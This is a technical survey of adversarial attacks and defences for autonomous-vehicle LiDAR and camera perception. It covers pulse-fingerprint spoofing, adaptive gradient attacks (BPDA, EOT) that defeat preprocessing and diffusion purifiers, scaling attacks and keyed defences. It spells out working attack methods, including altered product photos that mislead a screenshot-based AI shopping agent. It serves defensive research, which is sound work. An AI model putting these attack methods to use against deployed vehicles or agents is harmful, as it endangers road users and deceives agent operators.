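Manufacturers introduced pulse fingerprinting so that LiDARs on neighbouring cars would not interfere with one another. They don't publish the details, but researchers believe that the LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement and varies the interval between them. The receiver accepts an echo only if it consists of two pulses with the right interval, so it rejects false pulses that arrive singly or with the wrong spacing.

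A rapid train of pulses can still pass by accident. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, model the chance in an ideal case as

p = min(1, a/g)

where a is the timing error that the receiver tolerates and g is the gap between the attacker's pulses. If the gap is 20 times the tolerance, about 5% of the measurements accept a false pair. If the gap is no longer than the tolerance, all of them do. The receiver can't reduce its tolerance to zero, because its own timing is never perfect.

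The original removal attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting. Sending pulses faster should have helped, but it overheated the attacker's laser and reduced its peak power, and a false pulse has to be stronger than the real echo. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided the overheating by sending rapid pulses only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. Their attacker therefore needs to know roughly when the LiDAR scans each direction, and can learn this by detecting its infrared pulses with a photodiode. They call the attack gray-box because it requires this knowledge, though the attacker still doesn't know the random interval.

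This adaptive attack removed at least 96% of the points within the targeted angles on three commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting. In road tests against a car moving at 60 km/h, it succeeded 100% of the time until the car was 40 metres away. The researchers also attacked a vehicle running the open-source driving system Autoware, and the vehicle failed to detect a mock car ahead and crashed into it. The tests assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height.

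A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but doubling the number of pulses at the same strength would double the laser power, which could exceed the eye-safety limit. Using weaker pulses instead would shorten the LiDAR's range.

### A fingerprint in two dimensions

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a LiDAR chip that gets more information out of the same two pulses. For every shot, it varies both the interval between the pulses and the ratio of their strengths. Two detected pulses count as an echo only if both of these conditions hold:

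|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

- Δt and r are the interval and strength ratio that the LiDAR chose for this shot.
- Δt′ and r′ are the measured interval and ratio.
- τ and ε are the errors that the receiver tolerates.

The ratio between the pulses' strengths stays the same even though the light becomes much weaker. If the pulses leave with strengths of 5 and 3, and 1% of the light returns, they arrive with strengths of 0.05 and 0.03, which is still 5:3. This works only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light, so light strong enough to saturate it would make the comparison unreliable.

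If a pulse train produced a matching interval in one shot out of five, and one in ten of those pairs also had the right ratio, the sensor would accept a false echo in only one shot out of 50.

Measuring a pulse's strength normally requires a fast converter that runs all the time and uses a lot of power. Useful pulses occupy less than 1% of the time, so the chip switches its converter on only around a peak and takes three samples, one nanosecond apart. It then fits a parabola through the samples to find the true peak, because their spacing would otherwise limit the distance resolution to 15 cm. With values of 6, 10 and 8, the peak lies about 0.17 nanoseconds after the middle sample, a correction of 2.5 cm. Nonaka and colleagues report a resolution of 1 cm and 99% less power for the converter.

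The threat model assumes an attacker who can send pulses with any timing and strength and may know how the defence works, but can't predict the random values drawn for each shot. This is a white-box attacker with respect to the defence, because only those values are hidden.

The researchers directed the high-frequency removal attack at a prototype while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. They scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at two different strengths, and applied the fingerprint to the recorded data afterwards. This was less demanding than having the chip check a pair of pulses during each shot. Without an attack, all measurements succeeded with or without the fingerprint. Under attack, none succeeded without it and 73% succeeded with it, enough for the pedestrian to reappear.

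The 73% comes from an attack that was not adapted to the new fingerprint. Direct laser pulses tend to have very similar strengths, so most pairs in a steady train have a ratio close to 1:1, which a 5:3 fingerprint easily excludes. An attacker who knew the design, as the threat model allows, would vary the strength of the pulses to create many different ratios. Nonaka and colleagues state that they evaluated only the original removal attack. The earlier fingerprint also held up well against that attack but failed against the adaptive version.

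They also acknowledge that stopping an attacker who repeats the LiDAR's own pulses would require a separate defence. A faithful copy passes both checks because it has the right interval and ratio, although it can create false points only beyond the attacker's equipment.

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR avoids part of the problem by comparing returning light with the light it is sending, which makes it much less sensitive to outside light that doesn't match. Nonaka and colleagues consider it too expensive and complex for most cars at present.

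### Recovering the echo from a jammed signal

Rejecting a false pulse doesn't recover the real echo. In the chip experiment, 27% of the measurements were still lost. During a flood of false pulses, though, the real echo usually still arrives as a smaller peak that the LiDAR ignores.

After each shot, a LiDAR records how much light its receiver detects at each moment. It normally discards this record, called the full waveform, once it has found the strongest peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) recovers the smaller peaks from the full waveform. The method works on digitised data and is, strictly speaking, preprocessing, but it needs information that exists only inside the sensor.

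Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once and measure each return with a separate receiver. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so every receiver gets the same false pulses at the same time. The real echoes usually differ, because the lasers hit different surfaces. If three receivers all show peaks at 150, 400 and 650 nanoseconds, and one also has a small peak at 220, that peak probably comes from a real object 33 metres away.

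Yoshida and colleagues trained a network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the waveform as background, real echo or attack. The system removes the parts labelled as attack and takes the strongest remaining peak. A simpler method, deleting whatever the receivers have in common, left some false pulses in place and caused many false detections.

Recording thousands of road scenes under attack would have been impractical, so the researchers simulated the waveforms from existing driving datasets. They made the timing of the attack pulses slightly irregular so that the network could not rely on a regular rhythm. PULSAR-Net recovered at least 82% of the hidden vehicles in the simulated data, more than twice as many as a simple baseline. On a real LiDAR built with a major supplier, it recovered 92% when nothing was moving and 73% while driving. The 73% for Nonaka and colleagues' chip matches only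 by coincidence, because it is a percentage of individual measurements of a scene rather than of vehicles.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that an attacker can't send different pulses to different receivers, because the beam spreads too much over the distance. If so, the attacker can't easily remove the main clue. But PULSAR-Net is a neural network, so someone with a copy could search for a pulse train that it mislabels. Including irregular timing in the training data doesn't replace a test with such a pulse train, just as resistance to random noise is little evidence of resistance to adversarial examples.

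Normally only a LiDAR's manufacturer can add this defence, because most commercial LiDARs don't give customers access to the raw waveform (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026, *D-SLAMSpoof*).

### Redundant sensors

A carmaker that can't change the LiDAR can compare its readings with another source. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists an early proposal to use overlapping LiDARs, alongside a narrower receiving angle, random pulse directions and random waveforms. It notes that the researchers who suggested these measures did not think they met every requirement for a good defence. Two LiDARs of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a wide enough beam could affect both.

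A signal that deceives one kind of sensor is less likely to deceive a different kind. Nagata and colleagues studied vehicles that find their position by matching successive LiDAR scans. Their attack injects a false wall and gradually moves it, so the software calculates that the vehicle itself has moved. On an ordinary road, a 29 cm position error may take a car out of its lane.

Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate of the vehicle's movement with an estimate from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which laser light doesn't affect. It calculates

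D = w₁ × (direction error) + w₂ × (speed error)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen in simulation. If the LiDAR indicates that the car is drifting sideways at 2 metres a second and the inertial sensors indicate that it is going straight, both errors are large. When D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR position and navigates by the other sensors until the attack ends. The method detected false position changes with over 90% accuracy.

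Inertial estimates become less accurate over time, so they can replace the LiDAR only briefly. They also can't detect a pedestrian standing in the road. A camera can, but it helps only if the software gives its data enough weight, and the software in Hallyburton and Pajic's vehicle apparently did not.

An attacker with both a laser and a loudspeaker could attack both sides of the comparison, because sound near the resonant frequency of a gyroscope or accelerometer can disturb its readings. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors has strengths but can't protect a system completely. A LiDAR with authenticated pulses is also open to cross-field attacks. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can reach a LiDAR's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even in units that have passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests.

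### Deceptive objects that the sensor measures correctly

All of these defences look for signals that did not come from the scene, so they can't detect an attacker who changes the scene itself. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) points out that an attacker can create the same false LiDAR points by projecting laser light, by shaping an object or by placing one in the right position. Of these three methods, a timing check or a fingerprint can reject only the laser light.

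*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which LiDAR-based detection missed a whole car 80% of the time when the car had a specially shaped object on its roof. The new chip would accept every echo from the object, because each is a genuine reflection of the LiDAR's own laser.

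## Defences in preprocessing

Even a sensor that measures perfectly can pass a deceptive object on to preprocessing, which is the easiest place to add a defence. A filter in front of the network works with any model without retraining it, so a manufacturer can use a software update to add one to products already sold. Simple filters are also fast. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.02 milliseconds per image for rounding the pixel values and 0.74 milliseconds for JPEG compression, compared with 390 to 844 milliseconds for the networks behind these filters.

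Many of these defences did well in their first tests but badly once an attacker took them into account, often because the defence had only masked the gradient.

### Compression and rounding

An adversarial pattern consists of many small changes, so the simplest defences discard small differences. Bit-depth reduction, for example, rounds each pixel value to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, which also wastes a black-box attacker's queries. With 4 bits, the levels are 0.067 apart, so a pixel at 0.475 becomes 0.467, even if an attacker first raises it to 0.495.

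JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 frequency coefficients, which give the strengths of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose a coefficient is 43 and the step size is 20. The coefficient rounds to two steps, or 40. An attacker who raises it to 48 has no effect, because 48 also rounds to 40, but raising it to 51 gives 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20. Compression can therefore erase an attacker's pattern or amplify it, and an attacker who knows the step size can aim to have it amplified.

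In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put JPEG compression in front of an ImageNet classifier and allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. The system classified 70% of images correctly without an attack and 66% under an attack computed on the classifier alone. Accuracy fell to 5% when they designed the attack to get through the compression.

### Gradient masking

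Rounding leaves PGD with almost no gradient, because a very slight change to a pixel normally leaves its rounded value the same. PGD then doesn't move the pixel, so an evaluator who runs it through a rounding filter gets back almost the original image, apart from any random starting shift. The robust accuracy they report will be close to the clean accuracy.

This is gradient masking, because the adversarial inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it:

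- The defence contains a step without a usable gradient, such as rounding.
- The defence is random, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next.
- The defence runs a network many times in a row, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control on its way back through the chain.

They developed a way around the first problem and applied an existing technique to the second. For the third, they rewrote the attacker's search so that it avoided the long chain.

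### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real defence when it computes the system's answer, and replaces the troublesome step only when it computes the gradient. For a preprocessing step t and a network f, one round of the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker passes the current image x through the real t and the real f and computes the loss.
2. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the preprocessed image t(x). This is easy because it involves only the network.
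3. They carry this gradient back to x through a smooth stand-in for t. Most defensive filters change an image only slightly, so the simplest stand-in assumes that t does nothing.
4. They make a PGD step in the resulting direction and start again with the new image.

With the simplest stand-in, the approximation is

∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = t(x)

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and z stands for the network's input.

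Suppose a pixel starts at 0.475, the filter rounds to 4 bits and the attacker's budget is 0.03. According to the network's gradient, a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so the attacker moves the pixel to 0.485, 0.495 and then 0.505. The network still receives 0.467 after each of the first two steps. After the third, it receives 0.533, a change of 0.067, which is more than twice the budget.

If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, a shift of 0.03 carries only 45% (0.03/0.067) of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.067. The average change is 0.45 × 0.067 = 0.03, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore makes an adversarial pattern coarser but doesn't weaken it on average, which explains why such a crude stand-in works.

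When a defence alters the image more strongly, the attacker can train a network to imitate it, as Phan and colleagues did with ISPs, and use that network as the stand-in. Athalye and colleagues found it important to keep the real defence in the forward pass, because attacks that used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes were much less effective or failed completely.

### EOT

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random defences. An attacker who can't know which random values the system will draw looks for a change that works for most of them. At each step, they run the defence k times with different random values and average the gradients:

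∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

- t is the random preprocessing step, and tᵢ is the version that the attacker gets on draw i.
- E is the average over all the random values that the defence might use.
- k is the number of draws, often 10 or 20.

Suppose that the gradient for one pixel is 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in four draws of the random preprocessing. An attacker who used only the second draw would darken the pixel, but the average is 0.3, so brightening the pixel is the better choice. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5 compared with a single draw.

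If a random step also lacks a usable gradient, the attacker can use a stand-in that has one for each draw and average over the draws. The defender could add more randomness, but this also makes the network's own task harder.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attackers, and none of the defences had a certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows four of the seven.

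| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, rounding, JPEG and two ways of rebuilding the image | No usable gradient, randomness or both | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | No usable gradient | 50% | 0% |
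| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | Long chain of network runs | 46% | 9% |

Accuracies are comparable only within a row, because the papers used different images and counted them differently. The 32.8%, for instance, covers only images the classifier got right before the attack. The researchers behind that defence had considered averaging over many more random choices "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step.

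Athalye and colleagues changed what counts as evidence for a defence. They showed that a standard attack may fail simply because it has no usable gradient, whereas earlier evaluations had often treated such a failure as a sign of robustness. They asked researchers to design attacks specifically against their own defences.

They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking: black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, a single-step attack beats a repeated one, random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget doesn't increase the success rate, and an unlimited budget doesn't raise it to 100%. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because some defences mask their gradients without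 showing any of the five signs.

### Compression by neural networks

Newer compressors use one network to reduce the image to a short code and another to rebuild it. Both networks have gradients, but Räber and colleagues found that whether an attacker still needs BPDA depends on the compressor. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The attacks use ten PGD steps, and accuracy is measured over all images.

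| Compressor | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | PGD through the compressor | BPDA with a trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

BPDA removes almost all of Hyperprior's accuracy, although the defence looks invulnerable if the evaluator runs only PGD through the compressor. An attacker who ignores the compressor also does much better than that PGD attack, which is one of the five warning signs. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise made PGD no worse, so the gradient evidently contained no useful information.

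CRDR has a setting for realism, which is how closely the rebuilt images resemble natural photographs. At high realism, it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the original. For both versions of CRDR, the true gradient helped the attacker more than the stand-in did, so masking is a less likely explanation for the remaining accuracy. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic images suit the classifier better and that the invented detail obscures the adversarial pattern.

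Ten attack steps were too few to measure this defence properly. On a sample of 5,000 images, the high-realism version's accuracy fell from 36% after ten steps to 21% after 100 and 19% after 400. This levelling off suggests that some of the robustness is real. The low-realism version ended at 8%, partly because it was less accurate without an attack, but it also kept only 17% of its original accuracy, compared with 31% for the high-realism version. With twice the budget, the high-realism version fell to about 6%. Realism makes attacks harder, but the system still misclassifies about four out of five attacked images at the original budget, so it needs another defence.

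### Through RAW space and back

*All You Need is RAW* uses the camera's own processing as a defence. The idea is that an adversarial pattern in a finished colour image probably doesn't correspond to anything a sensor would record, so estimating the original RAW image and processing it into a colour image again may remove the pattern.

The defence has three parts. A network F estimates a RAW image from the colour image. A second network G turns this estimate back into a colour image, and so does S, a conventional software ISP. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two results:

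I = 0.7 · G(F(I′)) + 0.3 · S(F(I′))

where I′ is the incoming image and I is the cleaned one. The RAW image here is only an estimate. The defence starts from a finished picture and doesn't use the sensor's actual reading, so it can also protect a system that accepts ordinary image files.

Seven attacks on ImageNet classifiers tested the defence. Six of them, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, targeted only the classifier, so their results show how the defence performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. At a budget of 4/255, a defended ResNet-101 still classified 66% of images correctly after PGD and 59% after the fast gradient sign method. PGD, which took 100 steps, would normally be expected to do more damage than the single-step method. It probably did less because its perturbations were closely fitted to the unprotected classifier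 and survived the filter less well.

Under BPDA, the only attack that took the RAW defence into account, ResNet-101 still classified 38.9% of images correctly and Inception-v3 classified 36.4% correctly. The RAW defence clearly outperformed six older filters, with which accuracy under BPDA was between 0.03% and 6.4%. This test used a slightly modified version of the defence, which makes the result harder to compare with the others.

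BPDA works only as well as the differentiable substitute it uses, and this defence contains a good one. The paper includes S because S has no gradient, which is meant to stop an attacker who has the weights of F and G. But G does the same job as S, has a gradient, and contributes 70% of the output. An attacker can run the whole defence forwards and use G in place of S in the backward pass. Until someone reports results for this attack with many steps, 38.9% is best read as an upper limit.

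### Purification by a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at a time. A purifier uses it to clean an image in two stages. It first adds random noise to the image x:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image remains.
- z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

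The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, usually drawing fresh random values as it goes. With a = 0.9 and pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An adversarial pattern with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel by at most 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as strong. The model restores what a natural image would contain, which ideally excludes the pattern. Too little noise leaves the pattern in place, while too much may cause the model to replace the image's content as well.

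*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three practical reasons these purifiers were hard to attack: gradients that vanish or explode, the memory needed to compute them, and the large amount of randomness. Backpropagation normally stores everything the network calculates at every step, and a purifier may run its network hundreds of times. Evaluators therefore used approximate gradients.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by saving only the image and the random values at each step, then recalculating each step during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the computing time, but the graphics card has to hold only one step at a time. They tested the method on DiffPure, a well-known purifier, using 510 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and EOT with 20 draws. Without an attack, the system classified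 about 93% of the images correctly.

| Source of the attacker's gradient | Robust accuracy over all images |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 86.1% |
| Approximation in DiffPure's original evaluation | 70.6% |
| *DiffAttack*, as measured again by Du and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Exact gradient through every step | 42.8% |

The 70.6% comes from a different evaluation, in DiffPure's own paper, but the other three figures are directly comparable. BPDA had reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, yet it appeared to have almost no effect on DiffPure. Evaluators therefore can't rely on BPDA just because it defeated earlier defences. On another purifier, which makes 1,500 small changes to the image, 49.8% of images were still classified correctly under BPDA, compared with 6.1% under an attack using the exact gradient.

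The randomness also affects measured robust accuracy. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% when they purified each attacked image once, but only from 55% to 58% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purified copies.

Other attacks do not limit the change to each pixel. DiffBreak makes smooth, broad changes to the image and limits how different the result looks to a person. These changes resemble ordinary variation in natural images, so a diffusion model is less likely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in three trials with 64 images. The paper's own purifier held up better, but it has not yet been tested against an independent attack.

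Speed is a further problem for cameras. Räber and colleagues cite a diffusion purifier that needs over an hour to process 100 images on a powerful graphics card, or about 36 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 500 metres in that time.

### Purifiers for AI agents

Some AI agents use a computer by looking at screenshots of web pages, so a seller who uploads a product photo controls part of the model's input. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, studied an agent that chose among five products on a simulated shopping page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The changes were visible, up to 64/255 per pixel, but people could still recognise the products. Without a defence, at least one of eight prepared patterns succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

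Lin and colleagues tested each defence against two attackers who knew the agent's model and task. Only one also knew the defence, and that attacker ran 60 further steps through it, using BPDA for JPEG and EOT for the random defences. The table gives the share of the 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly, with 95% intervals. "Clean cost" is the accuracy lost on 200 unaltered pages, in percentage points.

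| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| Diffusion, extra noise where the model looks most | 3.0 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
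| The same, with more noise in the rest of the image | 5.3 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |

JPEG and Gaussian noise lost most of their apparent robustness once the attacker knew about them. The diffusion purifiers kept much more, even though the attack used their exact gradients. Lin and colleagues still describe these results as upper bounds. When they ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a fresh start, accuracy for the purifier with uniform noise fell from 95% to 80%, while the purifier with extra noise in selected areas lost only 2.5 points. They didn't report this check for the last purifier in the table, so its 80.8% is the least certain of the diffusion results.

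The amount of noise matters more than where the purifier adds it. Against the unaware attacker, doubling a uniform noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 51.7% to 85.0%. A level of 0.4 gave only 81.7% and reduced accuracy on clean input by 15.5 points. Removing the extra noise in the areas the model relies on most made no clear difference.

An attacker can also prepare for a defence without knowing its exact settings. In a separate test on 126 photographs containing text, Lin and colleagues designed patterns to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95. Compression at quality 20 still gave 66.9% accuracy, because that setting was far outside the range. When they added a pattern designed for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%. Part of JPEG's success had come from using a setting the attacker hadn't expected. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an outsider with query access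 can sometimes identify such a setting directly.

Purifiers can also destroy detail a system needs. Many shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels because their diffusion model works at that size. For questions about text in photographs, shrinking lowered accuracy by 35.7 points without any attack, compared with 4.0 points when the purifier processed the full-size image in overlapping tiles. A distant road sign also occupies only a small part of a camera image, so shrinking would probably cause a similar problem there.

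### Filters on small devices

Cameras and other small devices often use compact networks that need less computing power. Mukta and colleagues tested whether simple filters protect these networks as well as larger ones. They applied six filters (blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, rounding, resizing, and blurring followed by JPEG compression) to 500 images that three networks had all classified correctly. The attacker knew the network but not the filter, and used only the fast gradient sign method.

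At the smallest budget, the best filter for each network restored the correct label for 52.2% of images with ResNet-50, the largest network, but only 26.0% with MobileNetV2 and 0.6% with EfficientNetB0, the two compact networks. Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to compact networks processing colour channels separately before combining them. Three networks that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

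The result for EfficientNetB0 is also suspicious. Almost no filter helped at any budget, and a standard measure of similarity between the original and attacked images was always 4.56 decibels, compared with about 51 decibels for the other two networks at the smallest budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute the constant value to the network's internal rescaling of its input. But if the attacked images reached the network on the wrong scale, no filter could have helped, and the failure would have nothing to do with the network's design.

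They propose using the filters to detect attacks instead. The system would classify each image with and without a filter and reject it if the two outputs differed too much. They did not test this detector. In their experiments, one median filter made EfficientNetB0 misclassify 44.8% of clean images but restored none of the attacked ones. If attacked images keep their outputs after filtering, as the paper states, the detector would mostly reject clean images.

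*GateDrain* (2026) tests preprocessing filters against an attacker who knows about them. It studies small devices that answer only when their own network is confident and send other images to a larger network in the cloud. The attack makes the small network unsure, so the device sends nearly everything to the cloud and overloads the service. It doesn't aim for a wrong label. Preprocessing seemed to help against an attack that didn't account for it. Once the attack was adapted to the filter, the device forwarded at least 99.8% of 1,000 images under all twelve filter settings, compared with 46.3% when there was neither an attack nor a filter.

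### Attacks on the scaler

Preprocessing can also create a weakness that the network doesn't have. Nearest-neighbour resizing, for instance, keeps less than 5% of the pixels when it shrinks an image from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224.

An image-scaling attack changes only the pixels that the scaler keeps. The attacker takes a large photograph of a stop sign and replaces those pixels with the pixels of a small picture of a speed-limit sign. A person viewing the file sees a stop sign with some scattered dots, but the network receives only the speed-limit sign. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the input size but nothing else about the network. A more robust network wouldn't help, because "speed limit" is the correct answer for the picture it receives.

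The obvious remedy is a scaler that uses every pixel. If each output pixel is the average of about 21 input pixels, turning one of them from black to white changes the average by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. To insert another picture, the attacker would have to repaint much of the image, which people would notice. Bilinear scaling doesn't always provide this protection, because its basic form reads at most four input pixels for each output pixel and, at this ratio, ignores about 80% of the image.

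A better scaler stops an attacker from inserting a whole picture, but it still lets an ordinary adversarial pattern through. An attacker can exploit the scaler and the network together by hiding a faint pattern that fools the network in the pixels the scaler weights most. Research in 2022 found that most defences for the scaling step fail against this kind of joint attack. Such attacks need control over individual pixels, so they mainly threaten systems that accept image files.

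## What can be kept from the attacker: secrecy and randomness

Many preprocessing filters lost most of their effect once the attacker knew about them, so a designer may try to keep the defence secret. How well this works depends on what is secret. Anyone who buys the product can start studying its design, but a random number that a sensor uses only once may be useless by the time an attacker learns it.

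### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even when its enemies have captured it and know everything but the key. Security engineers still follow this rule. A manufacturer can replace a key much faster than a design that is already in a million cars.

Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker otherwise has only black-box access. They allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract information about it by querying the system.

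A fixed random vector added to a classifier's scores fails the extraction condition. If a published copy of the network scores an image (0.90, 0.10) and the product returns (0.93, 0.07), an attacker can subtract the first from the second to get the secret vector, (0.03, −0.03). New random values drawn for each input meet both conditions, as long as the defence still works when the attacker knows their distribution.

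A designer may hope to hide four different things.

| Secret | How it can leak | Can the defender replace it? | What a fair test gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Publications, staff, a dismantled product, probing | Only by designing another defence | The whole method |
| A fixed key | Someone reads it from the device or works it out from the outputs | Yes, but the network may need retraining | Everything except the key, plus queries, with a separate result for a leaked key |
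| Fresh random values | A predictable generator, or a signal that reveals the value before it is used | The system replaces them itself | The distribution but not the values |
| Parameters locked in hardware | Someone measures how the device responds to chosen inputs | Sometimes, with retraining | The device, and the best known way of measuring it, for as long as the parameters stay in use |

### Hiding the method

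Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) conclude in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that hiding the method could still benefit the defender. They tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models and found that attackers were more successful when their substitute network and the target were either both defended or both undefended.

However, this secret is only a yes or a no, so an attacker who can submit two images can prepare one with each kind of substitute. More detailed secrets take longer to uncover, but Nasr and colleagues narrowed down Magika's hidden offsets by probing.

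Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". An earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner used one, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. They regret not making this purpose explicit and ask other researchers not to cite the paper to justify studying such attackers.

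### Keys that scramble the image

A keyed defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018), the gray-box attacker knows the system's architecture, has the training and test data, and can get the classifier's output for any input, but has no direct access to the block that contains the key. The paper does not address a white-box attacker.

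Many keyed defences rearrange pixels. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) divides an image into blocks and shuffles the pixels of every block in the same secret order. A block of n pixels has n! possible orders, so a block of 4 by 4 pixels has 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³. The paper recommends storing the key on the provider's server. This suits a service that accepts uploads, but a car that must recognise signs without a network connection has to carry the key.

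*Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* has cars in mind and proposes a defence in front of the classifier:

1. The system scrambles the image with a secret key.
2. A denoising network, trained on attacked images scrambled with the same key, removes the adversarial pattern.
3. The system puts the pixels back in their original order and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

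The scrambling method, called the Baker map, cuts the image into vertical strips and stretches the pixels of each strip into rows. The key is the list of strip widths. Each width must divide the image's width evenly, and the widths must sum to it. For an image 4 pixels wide, (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) are two possible keys. An image 32 pixels wide has 47 million possible keys, and one 256 pixels wide has about 10⁶³.

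The researchers tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In the test below, the attacker knew the design and the training data but not the weights or the key, so they trained their own networks. For the two denoising defences, the researchers computed the gradient in several ways, and the table gives the most harmful result.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
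|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 7.1% |
| Training the classifier on attacked images | 84.7% | 70.2% |
| Denoising without a key | 93.6% | 62.4% |
| Denoising with a key | 92.4% | 77.9% |

The key accounts for 15.5 points of the headline 77.9%. Denoising and the secrecy of the weights provide the rest.

In a harder test, the attacker had the weights of both networks and lacked only the key. The attacker made up a new key at every PGD step, which amounts to EOT with one draw per step. This worked well against one round of scrambling, but adding a second round stopped it and only slightly reduced clean accuracy. PGD ran for at most 20 steps, so the attacker tried at most 20 keys per image, and a longer attack might do better. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* used 30 keys in a similar test of its own defence.

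The paper also tested an attacker who had the right key but separately trained weights. Accuracy was much lower than when the attacker had the wrong key. No test gave the attacker both the key and the weights, so a manufacturer would not know how much protection would remain if both leaked.

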